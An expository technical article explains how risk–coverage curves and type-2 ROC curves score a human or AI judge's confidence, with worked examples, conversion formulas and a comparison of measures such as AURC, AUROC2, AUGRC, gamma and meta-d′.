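# Risk–coverage curves and type-2 ROC curves: comparing human and AI judges and dividing judgments between them

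## Two ways to score a judge who may decline to answer

Risk–coverage curves and type-2 ROC curves both show whether a judge is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Machine-learning researchers use risk–coverage curves, which plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share of answers accepted. Psychologists use type-2 ROC curves, which plot how often a person is confident when right against how often they are confident when wrong. (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection.) Both graphs can be drawn from the same list of verdicts, each with a confidence and a mark for right or wrong.

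Such lists arise whenever someone checks an AI system's work. Suppose a language model has written a long summary of a patient's file, and a judge, such as a nurse or a second AI system, labels each sentence accurate or inaccurate and gives a confidence between 0 and 100. Whoever is responsible for the summary must decide which of these verdicts to act on and which to send to someone else. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that if a model reports which of its outputs are unreliable, people can spend their time checking only those. This works only if the errors are among the low-confidence outputs.

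### The terms

The judge in this example has two tasks. The type-1 task is to decide whether the sentence is accurate. The type-2 task is to decide whether that verdict is correct, which people usually do by giving a confidence rating. Researchers can ask a language model for a rating too, as Servajean and Servajean did with GPT-5 and two other models, using a five-point scale. With an image classifier, they more often take a number from inside the network, usually the softmax response, which is the largest of the values that the last layer gives to the candidate labels.

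To turn confidence into a decision, someone sets a threshold, accepts every verdict whose confidence reaches it, and withholds or refers the rest. Accepting a verdict is not the same as accepting the sentence, since a confident "inaccurate" is also an accepted verdict. Two quantities then describe the result:

- Coverage (c) is the number of accepted verdicts divided by the number of all verdicts.
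- Selective risk (r) is the number of wrong accepted verdicts divided by the number of accepted verdicts.

At full coverage the judge answers everything, and selective risk is one minus its accuracy (a). Lowering coverage should lower the risk if the judge tends to be more confident when it is right.

Psychologists sort the same verdicts into a two-by-two table, with rows for right and wrong and columns for high and low confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, take this table as the starting point for every measure of this kind. The type-2 hit rate (H2) is the share of right verdicts whose confidence reaches the threshold, and the type-2 false-alarm rate (F2) is the share of wrong verdicts whose confidence does. A judge with useful confidence has an H2 well above its F2. H2 and F2 have fixed denominators, the counts of right and wrong verdicts respectively, while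 the denominator of selective risk is the number of verdicts that reach the threshold, which changes as the threshold moves.

Both curves depend only on the order in which confidence ranks the verdicts. Psychologists call the quality of that order metacognitive sensitivity. It differs from calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being correct. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who answers 60% of a quiz correctly, and who rates each correct answer 90% likely to be correct and each error 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 85% would separate her correct answers from her errors perfectly. If she instead rated every answer 60%, her calibration would be perfect, but nobody could use her ratings to choose among her answers.

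Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, works differently from the two curves. To compute it, one groups the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*). Calibration matters to a reader who sees one verdict marked "80%" and has no other information, but it matters much less to someone who has a sample of verdicts with known answers. That person can use the sample to find the error rate at each threshold, even if the stated confidences are miscalibrated.

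### Where the curves come from

The psychological line of work is the older one. Fleming and Lau quote early work by Henmon, who found that confidence correlated positively with accuracy but would not call it a reliable index of accuracy. In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished two types of ROC curve in an acoustics journal. The first plots how often an observer reports a signal when there is one against how often the observer reports one when there is none. The second concerns the observer's own answers rather than the signal. To draw it from a four-point rating scale, one first counts ratings 2 to 4 as high confidence, then 3 and 4, then only 4. Each split gives one pair of H2 and F2 values.

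Galvin and colleagues (2003) worked out much of the mathematics. They used the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as the comparison of a noisy internal signal with a criterion, to show that an observer's type-1 performance determines the type-2 curve that ideal use of the evidence would produce. They also showed that the signals behind right and wrong answers do not follow bell curves of equal width. This contradicts the assumption behind a popular shortcut for estimating sensitivity from a single threshold, and is one reason Fleming and Lau recommend using the area under the whole type-2 curve instead.

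Pattern recognition researchers first studied this problem in machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a weight to each outcome (an error, a rejection, a correct recognition) and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described a system's performance by the trade-off between its error rate and its rejection rate. NIST, the American standards institute, graphed this trade-off in a test of digit-reading systems by rejecting characters in order of confidence and plotting the error rate against the rejection rate. Coverage is one minus the rejection rate, so this graph is a risk–coverage curve with its horizontal axis reversed.

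The modern names come from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), which plotted risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis, the reverse of later practice. The paper examines which trade-offs between the two are achievable in the favourable case where some rule available to the learner fits every label. A learner choosing from a finite set of rules can guarantee zero error on a share of cases that approaches 100% as training examples accumulate. With an infinite set, such as all linear classifiers, a learner that insists on zero error must decline every case under some distributions.

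Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the risk–coverage curve to deep networks. They preferred it to Chow's costs because people often cannot say what those costs are, such as how many needless handovers to the human driver are as bad as one autopilot error. It is easier to name a tolerable error rate and ask how many cases the machine can then handle. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both this problem and the reverse, in which one fixes the coverage and looks for the lowest risk.

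Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sorts a labelled sample by confidence and searches for a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate within a target. At each candidate threshold, it computes an upper bound on the true error rate from the number of accepted cases and the errors among them. It raises the threshold if the bound exceeds the target and lowers it otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their network was right about 93.5% of the time when it had to label every image. With a target of 1% error, it still labelled 78.6% of new images, with a measured error of 0.92% on those it labelled. They set the guarantee to fail at most once in a thousand times, assuming that new images come from the same source as the labelled sample.

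Their results also show that the error rate at a given coverage depends heavily on the confidence signal. On ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, they compared the softmax response with a signal that measures how much a network's output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. For the same network's predictions at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax response and more than 20% with the other signal.

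Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, complained that the field had no agreed way to score a confidence signal, and proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). They illustrated the curve with a network tested on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Its error rate was about 29% at full coverage and about 6% when it answered only for the half of the images on which it was most confident.

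### Ten verdicts, two curves

A judge gives ten verdicts. From most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Six are right and four are wrong, so the accuracy is 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold one verdict at a time gives all the data needed to plot both graphs.

| Accepted so far | Verdict just added | Coverage | Selective risk | H2 | F2 |
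|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/6 | 0/4 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0/2 = 0 | 2/6 | 0/4 |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 0/3 = 0 | 3/6 | 0/4 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.7 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 8 | right | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 6/6 | 2/4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 6/6 | 3/4 |
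| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/6 | 4/4 |

The last two columns give the type-2 ROC curve. It starts at the bottom left corner, rises by one sixth for every correct verdict and moves right by one quarter for every wrong one. The area beneath it consists of four rectangles, each a quarter wide, with heights of 3/6, 5/6, 6/6 and 6/6. This judge's AUROC2 is their total area, 20/24, or about 0.83. Pairing each of the six correct verdicts with each of the four wrong ones gives the same number, because the correct verdict has the higher confidence in 20 of the 24 pairs. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

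The other curve plots selective risk against coverage. Risk stays at zero up to a coverage of 0.3, jumps to 0.25, falls to 0.17, and then rises unevenly to 0.40. The curve is jagged because the sample is small (with 10,000 images, the CIFAR-100 curve rises smoothly). A coverage of 0.6 is better than 0.4 here, because it settles more cases with a lower error rate. Someone who tolerates a risk of 0.2 can accept six verdicts, while someone who needs eight of the ten cases settled must tolerate a risk of 0.25.

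AURC is the mean of the ten selective risks, 0.189. The formula in Geifman and colleagues accepts only verdicts strictly above the threshold, which taken literally leaves out full coverage. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, also accept verdicts at the threshold, which gives the ten values in the table. They rewrite AURC as a weighted sum of errors, which gives more weight to confident errors. The error in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the 0.189, while the one in last place contributes 0.010. An error raises the selective risk at every coverage from its own place onwards, whereas AUROC2 penalises each error only for the right verdicts ranked below it.

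Real ratings are coarser than this. Suppose the judge has only four steps, and gives the first three verdicts a 4, the next three a 3, the next two a 2 and the last two a 1. Some right verdicts now tie with wrong ones, and each such pair counts as one half. AUROC2 rises to 21.5/24, or 0.90, and AURC falls to 0.180, although the judge has no new information. Fleming and Lau describe AUROC2 as free of bias, meaning that a general habit of giving high ratings should not affect it. This holds on a fine scale, but on a coarse one AUROC2 can change depending on where the steps are placed. Servajean and Servajean found that in some of their tasks one model, Mistral-Medium-2508, used essentially two of its five steps.

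Ties also complicate the one formula that directly links the two literatures. Psychologists long measured sensitivity with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the sum of the two. Galil and colleagues give the formula as gamma = 2 × AUROC − 1. On the ten separate confidences, both sides equal 0.67. But gamma leaves out tied pairs, so on the four-step scale it is 19/21, or 0.90, while the formula gives 0.79.

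### Reading the plots

The type-2 ROC curve does not show accuracy or workload. If ten right verdicts of nearly the same confidence replace each right verdict in the table, and the four wrong ones stay where they are, H2 and F2 at the old thresholds do not change and AUROC2 is still 0.83, but the judge is now right 60 times out of 64. At the point where H2 is 5/6 and F2 is 1/4, the first judge settles 60% of its cases and errs on one in six of them, while the second settles 80% and errs on one in 51. Planning a checking team's work therefore requires the judge's overall accuracy as well as the curve. Knowing the accuracy also makes it possible to convert the type-2 ROC curve into the risk–coverage curve, or the reverse.

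The risk–coverage curve does show these things. Its right-hand end gives the error rate of a judge who answers everything, and the distance from any point to that end is the share of cases left for somebody else. The curve is weaker for comparing judges. Galil and colleagues warn that AURC is very sensitive to accuracy, which is why researchers have proposed several corrected measures. Suppose a third judge gets nine verdicts out of ten right, and its single error ranks fifth in confidence. Only four of its nine right verdicts rank above the error, so its AUROC2 is 0.44, slightly worse than random confidence. Its AURC is 0.085. Even if the first judge ranked all six of its right verdicts above all four wrong ones, its AURC would be worse, at 0.113.

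## Theory: converting one curve into the other

The two curves can rank judges differently because only the risk–coverage curve depends on accuracy. Given a judge's accuracy, a few lines of arithmetic convert either curve into the other.

### One threshold

Take a judge who gives N verdicts with accuracy a, so that aN of them are right and (1 − a)N are wrong. At any threshold, the accepted verdicts consist of H2 × aN right ones and F2 × (1 − a)N wrong ones. Coverage is the sum of these two counts divided by N, and selective risk is the wrong count divided by the sum:

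c = aH2 + (1 − a)F2

r = (1 − a)F2 / c

To go the other way, start from the product rc, which is the number of accepted errors as a share of all items. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this product the generalised risk. Wrong verdicts make up 1 − a of all items, so dividing rc by 1 − a gives the share of wrong verdicts that pass the threshold. The same step for the right verdicts gives H2:

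F2 = rc / (1 − a)

H2 = (1 − r)c / a

In the ten-verdict table, the row with a coverage of 0.6 has H2 = 5/6 and F2 = 1/4. The judge's accuracy is also 0.6. The first pair of formulas gives c = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and r = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, which match the table. The second pair gives F2 = 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 and H2 = 0.5/0.6 = 5/6.

The formulas work at every threshold, so anyone who knows the accuracy can redraw either curve from the other. A risk–coverage curve that runs to full coverage shows the accuracy, but a psychologist who publishes a type-2 ROC curve has to report the accuracy separately.

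The formulas convert published results in both directions. Galil and colleagues show that ResNet18, a small image classifier, is right on about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images and has a selective risk of about 0.5% at a coverage of 0.8. These figures give an H2 of 0.84 and an F2 of 0.08. In *New improved gamma*, Higham and Higham (2018) describe a hypothetical student who studies 50 word pairs, predicts how likely she is to recall each one, and then recalls 30. At a threshold of 50%, her H2 is 0.83 and her F2 is 0.15. If she had answered only where her prediction was at least 50%, she would have covered 56% of the test with an error rate of 11%.

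F2 is imprecise when a person makes few errors, because its denominator is the number of errors. A person who gets 47 of 50 questions right makes three errors, so her F2 can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one lucky guess shifts the whole curve. Experiments with people often have few trials, and the conversion cannot make up for that.

### Equal risk and equal coverage

In the type-2 ROC plot, H2/F2 is the slope of the line from the bottom left corner to a point. Rearranging the formula for selective risk gives

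H2 / F2 = (1 − a)(1 − r) / (ar)

so all points with the same selective risk lie on one ray from the bottom left corner, and a steeper ray means a lower risk. For the judge in the table, the ray for a risk of 0.25 has a slope of 2. It passes through the points (1/4, 3/6) and (2/4, 6/6), which are the two rows where the table shows a risk of 0.25, at coverages of 0.4 and 0.8. The diagonal, on which confidence is no better than random, is the ray for r = 1 − a. Accepting verdicts at random leaves the error rate where it was.

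Points with the same coverage also lie on a straight line, with slope −(1 − a)/a. For the judge in the table the slope is −2/3, and lines further from the corner have higher coverage. For a judge with 95% accuracy the slope is only −1/19, so the lines are nearly flat and coverage almost equals H2.

Both families of lines shift with the judge's accuracy, so a reader who overlays two judges' ROC curves needs a separate set of lines for each judge to read off risks or workloads.

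### The cheapest threshold

Suppose that accepting a wrong verdict incurs a loss of 1, referring an item incurs a loss of k, and accepting a right verdict incurs no loss. If a verdict has probability p of being wrong, accepting it incurs an average loss of p. Chow's rule minimizes the average loss by accepting the verdict when p is below k and referring the item when p is above k. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) also states the rule for errors with unequal losses, and notes that either choice is optimal when p equals k.

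The same rule picks out a point on the type-2 ROC curve. The average cost per item is (1 − a)F2 for accepted errors plus k(1 − c) for referrals, and substituting for c gives

cost = k + (1 − a)(1 − k)F2 − akH2

Lines of equal cost therefore have slope (1 − a)(1 − k)/(ak), and the cost falls towards the top left. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, the cost is lowest at the threshold where the curve has this slope.

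This agrees with Chow's rule. Lowering the threshold slightly admits more verdicts, equal to a small share d of all items. If a proportion p of these added verdicts are wrong, F2 rises by pd/(1 − a) and H2 rises by (1 − p)d/a. The slope of the curve at that threshold is the rise in H2 divided by the rise in F2, or (1 − a)(1 − p)/(ap), which equals the slope of the cost lines when p = k.

This expression looks like the one for rays of equal risk, with k in place of r, so the two quantities are easily confused. Selective risk, r, is an average over all accepted verdicts, while k is the chance of error of the last verdict worth accepting. Suppose a referral counts as 0.4 of an error, so k = 0.4. With the ten verdicts, accepting six gives one error and four referrals, a total loss of 2.6. Accepting either three or eight gives a loss of 2.8. The best choice is six, and its selective risk is 0.17.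 A manager who took k = 0.4 to mean "tolerate a risk of 40%" would accept all ten verdicts, for a loss of 4.

The table's curve is not concave, so some of its points never give the lowest loss. For any k between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when three, six or eight verdicts are accepted. Accepting exactly four is always worse than one of these, because the fourth verdict is an error and the next two are right. In a sample of ten, a non-concave stretch like this means little. In a large sample, it would mean that the judge is wrong more often at some confidence level than at a lower one, so a single threshold on raw confidence would no longer be the best rule.

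Franc and colleagues compare this cost rule with the two alternatives that need no price, a fixed risk and a fixed coverage. All three have a simple place on a concave ROC curve:

| Model | What the user fixes | What the rule then seeks | Position on the type-2 ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | Cost of a referral, k | Lowest expected cost | Where the slope is (1 − a)(1 − k)/(ak) |
| Bounded-improvement | Highest tolerable selective risk | Greatest coverage | Last crossing with the ray for that risk |
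| Bounded-abstention | Lowest acceptable coverage | Lowest selective risk | Crossing with the line for that coverage |

The preprint, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), calls the model in the last row "bounded-coverage". The published version calls it "bounded-abstention" and credits both this model and the bounded-improvement model to Pietraszek (2005).

Franc and colleagues prove that all three problems have the same kind of solution, which is to accept every verdict whose chance of error is below some threshold, refer every verdict above it, and decide at random on those exactly at it. Their proof covers any fixed classifier as well as the best possible one, so it also applies to a person whose verdicts nobody can change. Because the solutions share this form, every choice of coverage implies a judgment about how bad a referral is compared with an error. Someone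 who accepts six of the ten verdicts is behaving as if a referral were between 1/3 and 1/2 as bad as an error.

Random acceptance matters when ratings are coarse. When the ten verdicts are rated on the four-step scale, the top two steps hold six verdicts with one error, and the next step holds two, one right and one wrong. To reach an average coverage of 0.7, the user accepts all six verdicts on the top two steps and each verdict on the next step with probability 1/2. To reach a selective risk of 0.2, the user lowers that probability to 1/3, which gives an expected 1⅓ errors among an expected 6⅔ accepted verdicts. Varying the probability from 0 to 1 traces the straight segment between two neighbouring points on the ROC plot.

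Franc and colleagues show that if the user can tune the threshold on a labelled sample, a score only has to rank items by their chance of error. Without such a sample, Chow's rule requires stated probabilities that are accurate near k.

The rule also assumes that the loss from a referral is the same for every item. This is reasonable if each referral takes an hour of a specialist's time and the specialist is always right, but less so if the item goes to another fallible judge, because that judge will be more likely to err on some items than on others.

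### When one judge is better at every threshold

Judge A dominates judge B in risk–coverage space if A's selective risk is no higher than B's at every coverage. A dominates B in type-2 ROC space if A's H2 is no lower than B's at every F2. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that for two judges of equal accuracy, dominance in either space implies dominance in the other. They treat wrong verdicts as the positive class, which reflects the ROC plot about the diagonal from top left to bottom right but keeps the better curve on the upper left.

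The proof uses the conversion formulas F2 = rc/(1 − a) and H2 = (1 − r)c/a. Suppose first that A dominates in risk–coverage space, so that at every coverage c, A's risk r is no higher than B's. Since both judges have the same a, A's F2 at that coverage is no higher than B's, and its H2 is no lower. A's ROC curve never falls as F2 increases, so at B's value of F2 it is at least as high as B's curve.

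For the other direction, suppose A dominates in ROC space but has a higher risk than B at some coverage. By the same formulas, A has a higher F2 and a lower H2 than B at that coverage. Because A dominates, its curve is at least as high as B's at B's F2. A's curve would then have to fall to reach A's own point, which is further right and lower than B's. An ROC curve cannot fall, so no such coverage exists.

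Both halves of the proof assume that the two judges have equal accuracy, because they divide by the same a and 1 − a for both. If the accuracies differ, A can accept fewer errors than B at a given coverage and still have the higher F2, because A makes fewer errors in total and each one is a larger share of that total.

Ding and colleagues constructed an example of a complete reversal. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet to classify images, and it labelled 95.30% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then imagined copies that gave the same labels with the same confidence, except that the 20, 100 or 300 least confident correct labels became wrong. No copy can be better than the original, since it makes at least as many errors at every threshold. Yet the AUROC rose from 0.937 for the original to 0.981 for the copy with 300 extra errors. The AURC also rose, from 0.438% to 0.605%, but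 a lower AURC is better, so it correctly ranks the copy as worse.

The original makes 470 errors and the copy makes 770. Any threshold above the altered labels' confidence accepts the same images with the same errors in both, so c and r do not change. F2 falls by 39% because its denominator is the total number of errors, and H2 rises slightly because the copy has fewer correct labels. The copy's ROC curve therefore dominates the original's, while its risk–coverage curve matches the original's at low coverage and is worse at high coverage.

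The ten verdicts show the same effect. If the right verdict in eighth place becomes wrong, accuracy falls to 0.5 and AURC worsens from 0.189 to 0.222, but AUROC2 improves from 0.83 to 0.92. Two errors ranked above that right verdict, and the change removes those two misordered pairs. In reply to Ding and colleagues, Galil and colleagues point out that making the least confident right verdict wrong raises the AUROC only if some error already ranked above it. With perfect ordering, the AUROC is 1 before and after. Their reply explains why the AUROC rises, but a user of the altered network would still face more errors.

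A weaker result holds when accuracies differ. If A is at least as accurate as B, dominates B in ROC space, and has a concave ROC curve, then A also dominates B in risk–coverage space. The proof uses a hypothetical third judge with A's ROC curve and B's accuracy. By the theorem, this judge dominates B in risk–coverage space. Raising its accuracy to A's lowers risk and increases coverage at every point on the ROC curve. Returning to the old coverage therefore requires a stricter threshold, which never raises the risk on a concave curve.

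Often neither judge dominates, because their curves cross. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet classifiers whose curves do this. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better overall accuracy and a better AURC, but its accuracy doesn't exceed 95% at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half. A user who needs a risk under 5% can therefore use only ViT-B/32-SAM, while a user who needs an answer for every image should prefer EfficientNet-V2-XL.

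### The area under the generalised-risk curve

Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk for a target coverage drawn uniformly at random. Traub and colleagues propose replacing AURC with the area under the generalised-risk curve (AUGRC), which, unlike AURC, has a simple formula in terms of accuracy and AUROC2.

In a plot of the generalised risk, rc, against coverage, c, both coordinates are weighted sums of H2 and F2, since c = aH2 + (1 − a)F2 and rc = (1 − a)F2. Straight lines in the ROC plot therefore stay straight, and all areas shrink by the same factor. The unit square of the ROC plot becomes a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (a, 0), (1, 1 − a) and (1 − a, 1 − a). Its base is a and its height is 1 − a, so the factor is a(1 − a).

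A judge with perfect ordering accepts all the right verdicts first. The generalised risk stays at zero until coverage reaches a, and then climbs in a straight line to 1 − a. The area beneath is a triangle of (1 − a)²/2, which no confidence signal can remove. The real curve lies above this path, and the gap between them corresponds to the part of the unit square above the ROC curve. That part has an area of 1 − AUROC2, and in the new plot it shrinks by a(1 − a). Adding the gap to the triangle gives

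AUGRC = (1 − AUROC2) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

Traub and colleagues also draw this parallelogram, and they derive the formula by algebra as well. For the ten verdicts, the formula gives (1/6) × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. We can check this against the generalised risk at coverages from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The trapezoidal rule, which joins these points with straight lines, also gives an area of 0.12. Averaging the last ten values instead gives 0.14. The difference is (1 − a)/(2N), which approaches zero as the sample grows. Franc and colleagues had already used the plain average as a loss for training confidence scores, calling it SELE and describing it as a close approximation of AURC.

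If confidence is random, AUROC2 is 1/2 and the formula reduces to (1 − a)/2. AUGRC falls when either accuracy or AUROC2 rises and the other stays fixed. Twice AUGRC is the probability that, of two verdicts drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The first case has probability (1 − a)² and the second 2a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC2). Traub and colleagues also give this interpretation, but their wording omits the factor of two. For the judge in the table, the more confident of two random verdicts is wrong 24% of the time.

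Accuracy and AUROC2 together do not determine AURC, because AURC divides by coverage, which enlarges areas at the left of the plot more than areas at the right. Suppose the ten verdicts ran two right, one wrong, four right, three wrong. Accuracy would still be 0.6, 20 of the 24 pairs would still be in the correct order, and AUGRC would still be 0.12, but AURC would be 0.208 instead of 0.189. If they ran five right, four wrong, one right, the other numbers would still be the same, but AURC would be 0.167.

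### Gamma and ties

The formula linking AUROC2 to Goodman and Kruskal's gamma can also be derived by counting pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. Let C be the number of correctly ordered pairs and D the number of wrongly ordered ones. Gamma is (C − D)/(C + D). If no pair is tied, AUROC2 is C/(C + D), so gamma = 2 × AUROC2 − 1.

With T tied pairs, AUROC2 becomes (C + T/2)/(C + D + T), and

2 × AUROC2 − 1 = (C − D)/(C + D + T)

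The numerator is the same as gamma's, but the denominator also includes ties. Gamma is therefore larger whenever there are ties and confidence is better than random.

Higham and Higham sorted the predictions of their hypothetical student into ten, five and two bins. Her 30 right and 20 wrong answers make 600 pairs. The counts they report for C and D also fix the number of ties and the value based on AUROC2:

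| Bins | C | D | T | Gamma | 2 × AUROC2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 554 | 28 | 18 | 0.904 | 0.877 |
| 5 | 540 | 24 | 36 | 0.915 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 425 | 15 | 160 | 0.932 | 0.683 |

The student and her answers are the same in every row. As the scale becomes coarser, gamma rises and the measure based on AUROC2 falls. Gamma rises because the pairs that drop out are the close calls, where she is most often mistaken.

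Higham and Higham propose computing gamma from the ROC curve rather than from counts of pairs, and report that this came far closer to the true value in their simulations. But with two bins, the ROC curve has only one point between its corners, and the straight lines through that point cut off much of the area that a finer scale would reveal. The value of 0.683 is therefore too low as an estimate of what the student knows about her own memory. It correctly describes what someone could do with her two-step ratings, because counting a tie as one half is equivalent to choosing at random between the tied verdicts.

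The choice of measure therefore matters when a person rates confidence on a four-point scale and a network produces a continuous score. The person will tend to score higher on gamma, and the network will usually score higher on AUROC2, even if they are equally good at recognising their own errors.

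## Theory: which single number to report when accuracies differ

A benchmark that ranks dozens of judges usually gives each one a single score. If the judges are equally accurate, the choice of score matters less, because a judge that dominates on one curve also dominates on the other. When accuracies differ, researchers disagree about what the score should measure. Galil and colleagues use AUROC2 because they want to measure only how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. They argue that if the score also depends on accuracy, nobody can tell whether a new method has improved the confidence or only the verdicts. Ding and colleagues and Traub and colleagues want one score for the whole system, because an accepted error does the same harm whether it results from poor judging or poor confidence. Ding and colleagues chose AURC, and Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC to replace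 it.

### The case for a combined score

Ding and colleagues base their argument on the altered DenseNet, whose AUROC rose as its accuracy fell, while its AURC correctly worsened. Even altering only 20 of the 10,000 labels raised the area under the precision–recall curve, another common ranking score, from 43% to 52%, but AURC hardly changed. They conclude that ranking scores are fair only between systems that give the same verdicts, and that relying on them encourages people to build less accurate networks.

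They also say that reporting accuracy next to AUROC would not help, because readers still could not tell which network was best. This is slightly overstated, since accuracy and AUROC2 together determine AUGRC, but not AURC or the risk at any particular coverage.

Galil and colleagues call the altered network unrealistic, since a network that changed its label for an image would almost certainly change its confidence too. They then imagine altering labels until the AUROC reaches 1. Confidence would separate correct labels from incorrect ones perfectly, so a user could avoid every error. They count this as a real improvement.

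The ten verdicts show why it is not. Raising that judge's AUROC2 to 1 in this way requires changing every right verdict below the first error to a wrong one, which leaves three right verdicts followed by seven wrong ones. A user can accept the first three without error, but could already do so with the original judge. Accuracy falls to 0.3, and AURC worsens from 0.189 to 0.371.

Their evidence from real networks is more persuasive. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. The perverse incentive that Ding and colleagues fear therefore did not show up among these networks overall. But the relationship between AUROC and accuracy depends on which networks one compares. The correlation was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.68 among 28 networks of a design called XCiT.

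### The case for ranking alone

Galil and colleagues answer with their own example, in which two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's 0.6 predictions never acts on a wrong one, whereas each of A's predictions has a 5% chance of being wrong.

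AUROC2 shows this clearly, at 0.5 for A and 1 for B. AURC instead ranks A first, at 0.05. The paper gives 0.12 for B, but the area under B's curve is about 0.23 if one accepts the tied errors in random order. Expected calibration error also ranks A first, as does the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. AUGRC, a later measure, does no better, at 0.025 for A and 0.18 for B.

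Which model is better depends on the cost of a referral. Suppose again that an accepted error costs 1 and a referral costs k. Accepting all of A's predictions costs 0.05 per item on average. B's user declines 60% of the items and makes no errors, for an average cost of 0.6k, so B has the lower cost whenever k is below 1/12. This holds even when k is below 0.05 and the best use of A is to decline everything, because that costs k per item, which is more than 0.6k. An investor who passes up a share loses little, so the example assumes a k close to zero. A team that pays a specialist for every referral may have a k above 1/12, in which case AURC and AUGRC rank the two models correctly.

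Galil and colleagues think other measures suit some tasks better than AUROC2. For example, they would use calibration error or the Brier score to judge a weather forecaster, who cannot decline to give a probability each day.

### AUROC2 depends on the type-1 task

AUROC2 is a ranking score, so it is supposed to leave accuracy out, but it still depends on accuracy even though its formula does not contain the number of right and wrong verdicts. A judge with better evidence about the items also has better evidence about its own errors, and signal detection theory shows how large this effect is.

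*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes the standard model, in which every item produces an internal signal. The signals for the two kinds of item, such as accurate and inaccurate sentences, follow two bell curves of equal width. Type-1 sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of these curves in standard deviations. An unbiased observer calls a sentence accurate if its signal is above the midpoint between the centres. An ideal observer also bases its confidence on the signal's distance from that midpoint.

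To find this observer's AUROC2, draw one accurate and one inaccurate sentence at random. The accurate one has the higher signal with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. There are three ways the observer can judge the pair:

- If it judges both correctly, which has probability a², the two signals lie on opposite sides of the midpoint and the accurate sentence certainly has the higher one.
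- If it judges both wrongly, the accurate sentence certainly has the lower signal.
- If it judges exactly one correctly, which has probability 2a(1 − a), both signals lie on the same side. The accurate sentence then has the higher signal only if the right verdict is the more confident one, and the chance of that is AUROC2.

Adding up the cases gives

Φ(d′/√2) = a² + 2a(1 − a) × AUROC2

This observer's accuracy is Φ(d′/2), so d′ fixes everything else:

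| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their evidence perfectly. A person whose AUROC2 rises from 0.66 to 0.80 when the items get easier may therefore be no better at recognizing her own errors. For the altered DenseNet, AUROC2 moved in the opposite direction from accuracy because Ding and colleagues placed the new errors at the bottom of the ranking by hand. When accuracy falls because the evidence is weaker, errors also appear higher in the ranking.

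Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. To estimate it, researchers fit the signal detection model to the counts of each rating among right and wrong answers, holding fixed the person's relative bias towards one of the two answers. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. Suppose a person has a d′ of 2, but her type-2 ROC curve is that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. Her meta-d′ is 1 and her M-ratio is 0.5. Another person with the same curve but a d′ of 1 has an M-ratio of 1, because she uses all the evidence she has when rating her confidence.

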